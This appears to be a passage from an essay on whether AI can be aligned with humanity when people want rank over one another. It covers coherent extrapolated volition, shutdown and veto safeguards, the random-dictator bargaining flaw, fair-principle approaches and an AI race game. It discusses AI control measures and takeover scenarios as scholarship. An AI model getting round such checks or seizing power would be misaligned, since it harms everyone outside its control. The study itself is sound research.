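Goetz had considered directly giving everyone the sensations that people get when others affirm their high status, but he rejected the idea. He argued that if computation produces conscious experience, then all that matters about a person's values is their formal properties. One of those properties is that status is zero-sum, and an AI can't remove that property without destroying the value.

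This argument works better against changing what Ana wants than against deceiving her. A drug that made her feel satisfied and removed any thought of Ben would change the computation in her brain and therefore, on Goetz's premise, her experience. But a sufficiently good simulation would send her brain the same signals as a real victory. The computation in her brain, and so her experience, could then be the same as if she had won, even though nobody outside the simulation had lost.

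Goetz's conclusion can stand without that premise. Ana wanted to be ahead of Ben, and she isn't. Nozick made a similar point about a machine that could give people any experience they liked. He thought we wouldn't plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and not just feel as though we had done them. An aggregator that aims only at happiness, as Yew-Kwang Ng proposed, could still count Ana's contentment as a complete success, but one that aims to satisfy preferences could not.

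### Creating someone to look down on

An AI might answer the objection by filling Ana's universe with real inferiors. Yampolskiy suggests that its other inhabitants could be philosophical zombies, which behave exactly like people but experience nothing. Zombies wouldn't suffer by losing to Ana. But they also wouldn't know or care that she was ahead, and they would show admiration without feeling it.

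If a user's rivals are conscious, she really does outrank someone, but the AI has created people so that they will lose to her. Suppose that 10,000 users each want to be first in a group of ten conscious beings, including themselves. The AI has to create nine rivals for each user, or 90,000 in total. An aggregator that gives every conscious being equal weight has to count them all, and only one in ten of the enlarged population comes first, the same proportion as in any ranking of ten. Yampolskiy wants to give users freedom without infringing on the preferences of other sentient beings, so creating conscious inferiors would violate his condition.

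It may not be possible to choose between these cases. If Goetz is right that the appropriate computation is enough for consciousness, then a rival detailed enough to fool Ana for a lifetime might have to be conscious too. An AI that couldn't tell whether its characters were conscious would risk creating victims whenever a user asked to be a tyrant.

Designers could try to create conscious rivals who enjoy coming last. This would remove the disappointment, but it might also make winning pointless for Ana, who may want to beat people who were trying to beat her. Many would also object to creating people to be looked down on, even if they enjoyed it.

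Yampolskiy mentions a gentler possibility, in which two or more people agree to share a universe. Each would give up some of what they would have had alone, and each could leave if the arrangement stopped suiting them. Ana and Ben could then compete for real, which would satisfy people who want a fair contest with a genuine opponent and can accept losing. But people who kept losing could leave, and Ana would soon have nobody to outrank unless she offered them something to stay. Robert Frank thought productive workers strike the same deal with the colleagues who rank below them.

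### Which positional wants each remedy meets

Rights let people pursue any positional want by lawful means, but they can't guarantee that anyone will get it. The other two remedies can meet some wants outright:

| What a person wants | Many ladders | Separate universes |
|---|---|---|
| To have no less than others | Not reliably, since incomes and houses can still differ | Yes, if the universes are equally good |
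| To come first in something | Yes, if they value an activity they are good at | Only against simulated rivals |
| To feel superior | Yes, if they can ignore the ladders they are low on | Yes |
| To have real people's admiration | From people who value the same activity | Only in a shared universe |
| To outrank a particular person or group | Only in an activity where they happen to be better | No |

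Both remedies are most useful to people who are flexible about whom they compare themselves with. Francis was not, since he wanted the same Milan that Charles wanted, and neither a reputation for poetry nor a simulated duchy would have given it to him.

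## Whether an AI can be aligned with humanity as a whole

None of the remedies discussed so far would give Milan to both Francis and Charles. An AI meant to be aligned with humanity would still have to deal with people like them, and what it should do depends on what "aligned with humanity" means. Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom* that several well-known definitions of alignment refer to "our" objectives, or to what "we" want, without making clear who "we" are. The word could mean one user, one country or everybody alive.

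The phrase can mean at least four things:

- The AI maximises a combined utility function.
- It acts only where people's considered wishes agree.
- It follows rules that people with opposed aims could accept.
- It serves individual users, within limits that protect everybody else.

On any of these readings, an AI with enough medicine would treat both Ana and Ben. The readings give different answers when both want to come first.

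### Maximising a combined utility

An AI could follow Harsanyi's theorem and maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Korinek and Balwit treat such a complete social ranking as an ideal that is unattainable in practice. In their ideal, society ranks every option the AI might face and operates the AI itself. A perfectly altruistic operator could stand in for society, but would become a dictator as soon as the operator was wrong about society's preferences.

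An AI can add up people's positional preferences, but if it follows the total, the larger of two opposed groups can win every time, even when members of both care equally strongly. The smaller group could fairly complain that this AI is aligned with the majority and not with them.

The AI's designers also have to decide which preferences to aggregate. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish *welfare* preferences, about a person's own life, from *all-things-considered* preferences, which also take in morality and other people. Most users might say that they would personally enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, but this doesn't show that they think such a model should exist. A football supporter may be delighted when their team gets an undeserved penalty and still think that referees should be fair. If an AI asked rival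 supporters what they would enjoy, their answers would conflict, but if it asked how referees should behave, they would broadly agree. Using all-things-considered preferences doesn't, however, reconcile people who believe, all things considered, that their own group ought to rule.

### Acting only where considered wishes agree

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very capable AI should first work out what people would want if they were wiser. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take A, and his *volition* is to have B. The AI would start from a model of everyone alive and extrapolate their wishes by asking what they would want after four changes:

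- They knew more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They thought faster, so that they noticed better ways of getting what they want.
- They were more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. If his real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing, his volition doesn't include the murder.
- They had "grown up farther together", so that the AI takes account of how people would influence one another.

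The AI then acts where the results are *coherent*. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes that is not countered by strong disagreement from others. This differs from a majority vote, because a firm wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. The AI also needs less agreement to keep humanity out of a narrow range of futures than to steer it into one.

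When the AI can't predict what people would decide, it leaves their options open. If humanity's wishes as a whole are too chaotic to extrapolate, it stops and calls a programmer or shuts itself down. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on an online reference site, gives an example. If nearly everyone wants not to be killed by an AI that turns the world into paperclips, but people disagree about pizza toppings, a CEV-based AI should prevent the killing and leave the toppings alone.

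Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point. It would first work out what system humanity wants, and that system might replace CEV. Arbital recommends CEV only for developers who can already align an AI with very complicated goals, and not for their first attempt.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) treats rivalry differently from a sum of utilities. If 60 people support one team in a match and 40 equally keen people support the other, the sum is higher when the majority's team wins. CEV would leave the result to the players, because the supporters' wishes aren't coherent. Yudkowsky expected group hatreds to cancel out in the same way. The wishes of Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis oppose each other, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up.

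Leaving a conflict alone can still help one side. If the AI takes no position on Milan, whichever king has the stronger army will probably take the city. CEV might limit the damage, since the people of Milan would presumably object very strongly to a siege, but it wouldn't settle who should rule them.

### Advice without names

Yudkowsky considered a man called Dennis who thinks he should own the world. Yudkowsky would let anyone advise the AI's programmers to listen to Dennis, but would delete the adviser's own name from the advice. People who can't ask for the world for themselves have little reason to recommend giving it to Dennis. Yudkowsky thought that under this rule, even terrorists who wanted their religion to triumph would advise a programmer of another faith to include everybody.

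The rule removes "I" and "my group" from arguments about how to design the AI, but people can still favour principles that suit them. A commenter on the Arbital page imagines Carol, who is rich and wants to weight people by their present influence, and Evelyn, who has many children and wants to count future generations. Both principles can be stated without naming anyone. A majority group could likewise argue for majority rule in general terms.

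Removing names from the advice does not remove them from the wishes that the AI extrapolates. Yudkowsky accepted that 80 per cent of humanity might be selfish even on reflection and vote to disenfranchise the rest. He refused to prevent this by writing a bill of rights into the first version, because he expected to get some of the rights wrong. He did allow for a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop the AI.

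Arbital describes a more elaborate safeguard. The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes, then extrapolates the wishes of the people who contributed to building it and uses these only to accept or reject the first result. If the result is rejected, the AI starts again without the parts of people's decision-making that would act with no concern for others if they had unchecked power. The new result goes through the same test, and a second rejection shuts the project down. This safeguard filters preferences by what someone would do with power, not by whether they feel envy. Ana's wish to finish first would pass if she would still look after the other runners' interests, while Dennis's wish to own the world would probably fail. The safeguard also gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

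A small number of spiteful people could defeat a careless design. Under one proposal for settling conflicts, representatives of everyone bargain, and if the talks fail, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with seeing the danger. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and the others value a good future at 1 and the hell at −100. If the talks fail, the others can expect

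0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

They would do slightly better to give the 1 per cent every resource in return for a future worth 0 than to risk the lottery. Yudkowsky agreed that this is reason enough not to start from a random dictator.

### Would reflection dissolve the wish for rank?

CEV would have much less conflict to resolve if people who knew more and thought longer lost interest in outranking each other. Yudkowsky gave reasons to hope for this. Some quarrels rest on factual mistakes, such as zero-sum beliefs about trade, and others come from impulses that people would rather not have. In Arbital's example, someone wants to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, but might change their mind on seeing how much bitterness lay behind the wish.

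The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that convergence on reflection is a "convenient" empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Human beings have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, but nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to make their values converge. Moral theories that agree about everyday cases, such as not stealing from the poor, can recommend very different things to someone with unlimited power. Classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while those who care only about preventing suffering might prefer it empty. A person with a false belief about the world eventually makes bad predictions, but there may be nothing similar to correct a person's values.

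Carlsmith adds that much of what people want is pleasure and status for themselves, their families and their communities. Perhaps these wishes fade on reflection, or people eventually have enough and turn to the common good, but that too needs evidence. He still expects many people to use power far better than an AI that wanted only paperclips, and he doesn't conclude that people would use it terribly.

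Indexical wants make the hope harder to fulfil than Carlsmith's general argument suggests. If reflection gave Ana and Ben exactly the same psychology, but both still wanted "that I finish first", they would still disagree about who should win. To end the disagreement, reflection would have to weaken that wish or replace it with one that doesn't refer to the person who has it. The moral theory behind CEV doesn't guarantee that this will happen. In Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, what "right" means for a person depends on extrapolating that person's mind at a particular moment, so "right" can mean different things for Ana and Ben.

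Knowing more can also make a low rank hurt more, as it seemed to when people in Norway and California could look up other people's incomes. These studies suggest that knowing more and caring less about rank are separate changes, though they don't refute Yudkowsky, because neither group had the long reflection he had in mind. Reflection seems most likely to reduce group rivalries that depend on mistaken beliefs about trade or about the other side's intentions. There is little reason to expect it to stop two athletes from both wanting to win.

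### How much unanimity can settle

Korinek and Balwit's definition of social alignment requires only a *partial ordering*, not a complete ranking. People may agree that A is better than both B and C while disagreeing about B and C. An AI then violates social alignment if it chooses B when A is available, but society gives it no instructions about choosing between B and C.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla run a race, and either all of them are healthy or all of them are ill. With six possible finishing orders, there are 12 outcomes and 66 pairs of outcomes to compare. If each would rather be healthy and last than ill and first, they agree on all 36 comparisons between a healthy outcome and an ill one. They agree on none of the other 30, because any change in the finishing order moves one person up and another down. An AI that follows the partial ordering they agree on will look after their health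 but have no basis for preferring one finishing order to another.

Korinek and Balwit suggest extending the ordering by accepting *near*-universal agreement. This is sensible for saving lives, where a few dissenters shouldn't have a veto, but it can fail badly for rank. If 100 people are in a single ranking, moving the leader to the bottom raises everyone else one place, so 99 per cent favour it. The same is true of moving the next leader. After 100 such moves everyone is back where they started, and an AI that acted on 99 per cent agreement would keep repeating the cycle.

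Yudkowsky's version can avoid this because it accounts for how strongly people object. The 99 people who rise gain one place each, and the former leader loses 99. If every place matters equally, their wishes cancel and the AI leaves the ranking alone. But this requires comparing the strength of different people's wishes, and the leader has an incentive to exaggerate.

Agreement also shrinks as groups grow. The members of a club may share detailed views about how an AI should behave, but Korinek and Balwit expect humanity as a whole to agree on much less. Their examples of almost universal agreement include avoiding human extinction and keeping people involved in the most important decisions autonomous weapons make. They also think nearly everyone would object to an AI that replaced all human labour and left people without enough to live on.

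People sometimes accept a contest as a fair way to choose a winner. Most societies let a company take customers from a rival by improving its AI, despite the rival's large loss, as long as the companies obey the law and consumers benefit. An AI that helps its owner compete can therefore be socially aligned even though it makes someone else worse off. The difficult cases are those in which people want different winners and haven't accepted any contest as fair.

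### Rules for people who go on disagreeing

Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the main task is to find fair principles for AI rather than the true moral theory. Someone who found the true theory couldn't count on persuading everyone else, and an AI that imposed it would dominate those who disagreed. Giving people what they would want if they were rational and well informed wouldn't be enough either, because a rational, well-informed person can still wish to hurt others.

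Gabriel discusses three ways of finding fair principles. One is to look for an *overlapping consensus*, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. Human rights are a promising example. Some people support them because they believe life is sacred, and others because rights have been useful in restraining states. Rights against violence have wide support but leave many choices open, while rights to goods and services give an AI more guidance but have less support.

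Agreement on the wording of a principle may also be shallow. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including fairness, but large differences in how people interpreted them. Two rival groups might both endorse "a fair share of power for us" and still disagree, as Francis and Charles did.

Another method uses Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose principles for AI without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests that they would want opportunities for human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. They can't design rules to favour their own group because they don't know which group that is. They might still know that many people enjoy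 winning and that nobody enjoys subjection, which would give them reason to permit contests but limit what the winners may do.

Gabriel's remaining option is to aggregate people's views or combine them through democratic methods such as voting and discussion. People could vote on principles for how an AI should treat a contest without deciding who wins it, but a majority could vote for rules that favour itself.

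Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the single AI that serves everyone's combined preferences with many AIs, each following norms suited to its role and negotiated by the people affected. This would avoid the problem in Medlin's argument, where an AI that combines the preferences of four people has to want each of them to win. Ana's AI coach can try to make her win, Ben's can try to make him win, and an AI referee can enforce the rules without favoring anyone. None of the three AIs has contradictory aims. People still have to agree on the referee's rules, and the arrangement works only while no coach is powerful enough to overrule the referee.

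That condition is central to a 2025 essay by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, who borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's comparison of social progress to sewing a patchwork quilt. They reject the assumption that rational people with enough time and information will eventually agree. They treat disagreement as permanent and argue that courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise let people cooperate without sharing values. People may obey a ruling because they accept the court's authority, fear punishment by the state, benefit from the system or are simply used to it.

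On this view, the greatest danger is that a person, an AI or a coalition gains overwhelming power. Leibo and colleagues would spread authority across many institutions that can monitor and penalise one another. Carlsmith similarly observes that people can live together partly because they never have to find out what their neighbours would do as dictators of the universe. But he warns that having many powerful AIs isn't enough if none of them cares about people, because people might then have no more protection than they would under one such AI.

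### Would a group that wants to dominate accept the rules?

Most people who want their group to win can accept rules of this kind, because the rules still let a party try to win elections or a team try to win the cup. A group that wants to rule over others permanently is a harder case.

Suppose the group values ruling at 1, living under shared rules at 0 and being ruled by its rivals at −L. If it has a chance p of winning a struggle, and we ignore the cost of fighting, it expects p − (1 − p)L. It will prefer to fight only if

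p > L ÷ (1 + L).

If being ruled is twice as bad as ruling is good, a group needs more than a 67 per cent chance of winning to prefer fighting to accepting the rules. If it is ten times as bad, the group needs about 91 per cent. Groups that are unsure of winning have good reason to accept the rules, and the destruction caused by fighting gives them another. A group nearly certain of victory has no such reason. A group that accepts the rules while it is weak may also break them once it becomes strong.

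People may find it easier to agree before they know who will be powerful. Arbital makes this argument for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). While nobody has computed what people's extrapolated wishes would be, Alice can't easily persuade Carol that an AI should follow Alice's and not Bob's, so all three have reason to settle on including everyone. The argument weakens if Alice already has a large lead, because she may then need little help from Carol.

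The rules can still be fair to a would-be ruler who has no selfish reason to obey them, because they require the same sacrifice of every group that would like to dominate. Arbital argues similarly that people excluded by its safeguard have no consistent complaint if they think it acceptable to act without regard for others, since others are then treating them the same way. This is a good answer to the complaint, but only the power of everyone else can stop a confident army from attacking.

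### Serving individual users

An AI company could build assistants that each serve the person using them, and so avoid having to define what humanity wants. Korinek and Balwit call this *direct* alignment. In their example, Mark runs a social network with an AI that maximises the time people spend on it. If he learns that the AI also polarises politics but keeps using it, the AI is aligned with Mark but misaligned with society.

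Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that a good assistant should also respect the preferences and values of people other than its user. It might try to dissuade a user who, in anger, wishes someone harm, and refuse to harm anyone directly. AI developers' published rules combine service and limits in a similar way. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation and harm minimisation among the others. The models should serve what people value within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of what they value.

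In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic distinguishes *principals*, on whose behalf Claude acts, from everyone else. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products with Claude, and users. If Claude negotiates for a user, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. Anthropic also forbids Claude from helping any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society.

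Such limits rule out some ways of competing, but they still let an assistant help one user win at another's expense. If Ana and Ben apply for the same job, Ana's assistant may improve her application but may not invent a qualification or sabotage Ben's. If Ana gets the job, Ben does not, and no reasonable rule about harming third parties could forbid that. An assistant that refused to make anyone worse off by comparison couldn't help people apply for jobs, train for races or run for office. Serving users one at a time therefore doesn't resolve the conflict between them, and may favour those who can afford a better assistant.

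The limits matter more when the user is a government or a political movement. An assistant may write a party's speeches, since people have accepted elections as a contest, but helping the party abolish elections would break the rules of that contest. Anthropic's prohibition on seizing power is aimed at such cases, though people will dispute which uses of power are legitimate, and the company has to settle those disputes or choose who does.

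### The sceptic's case and what nearly everyone rejects

A sceptic can argue that "aligned with humanity" means nothing in the cases where it matters most. Everyone already agrees that disease and starvation are bad. The most bitter conflicts are about who governs, who owns scarce goods and whose group comes first, and an AI can't take everyone's side in those. Its developers must choose whom to include, how to weigh them, what counts as reflection and what happens if nobody agrees, and each choice favours some people over others. Telling the AI to stay out of the conflict favours whoever is already strongest. On this view, developers who say they serve humanity are serving their own idea of who should get what.

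Some AIs can be closer to being aligned with humanity than others, even though the sceptic is right that no neutral procedure exists. In an example from Arbital, two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind. You should bring one they both like, if there is one, and otherwise perhaps toss a coin, but you shouldn't bring poison in any case. Similarly, an AI that killed everybody would fail both Francis and Charles, and an AI can prevent what nearly everyone rejects without deciding who should come first.

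This includes extinction, the permanent loss of human control to an AI that nobody wanted, mass poverty after machines have taken all the jobs, and wars that both sides would rather avoid. It probably also includes most improvements in health and safety, which were among the least positional things in the surveys. A tiny minority might rather see the world destroyed than see a rival win.

An AI can't use it to decide who should rule Milan, how to share whatever remains scarce when everyone is rich, or how much to give up for safety. Leibo and colleagues point out that people stop agreeing on "prevent human extinction" once they ask which sacrifices are acceptable, and that many cultures put sacred values above survival.

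Rivalry can make those sacrifices seem too great even to people who dread the result. Suppose two countries can each race to build a powerful AI or hold back. Each country that races adds 2 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Both value being ahead at 1, being level at 0, being behind at −1 and extinction at −10. If both race, each has an even chance of getting ahead. Each cell shows the first country's expected value, then the second's.

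| | Second holds back | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| **First holds back** | 0, 0 | −1.18, 0.78 |
| **First races** | 0.78, −1.18 | −0.4, −0.4 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both consider extinction ten times as bad as falling behind. An AI that served only the first country's government would help it race, but one that acted on what the two countries agree about would hold both back, because both prefer the outcome where neither races (0) to the one where both do (−0.4).

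That agreement depends on the two countries starting out even. If the first country is already ahead, holding back leaves the second permanently behind, which it values at −1, so it would prefer a race, which it values at −0.4. The second country would accept staying behind only if it thought extinction was more than 25 times as bad as being behind.
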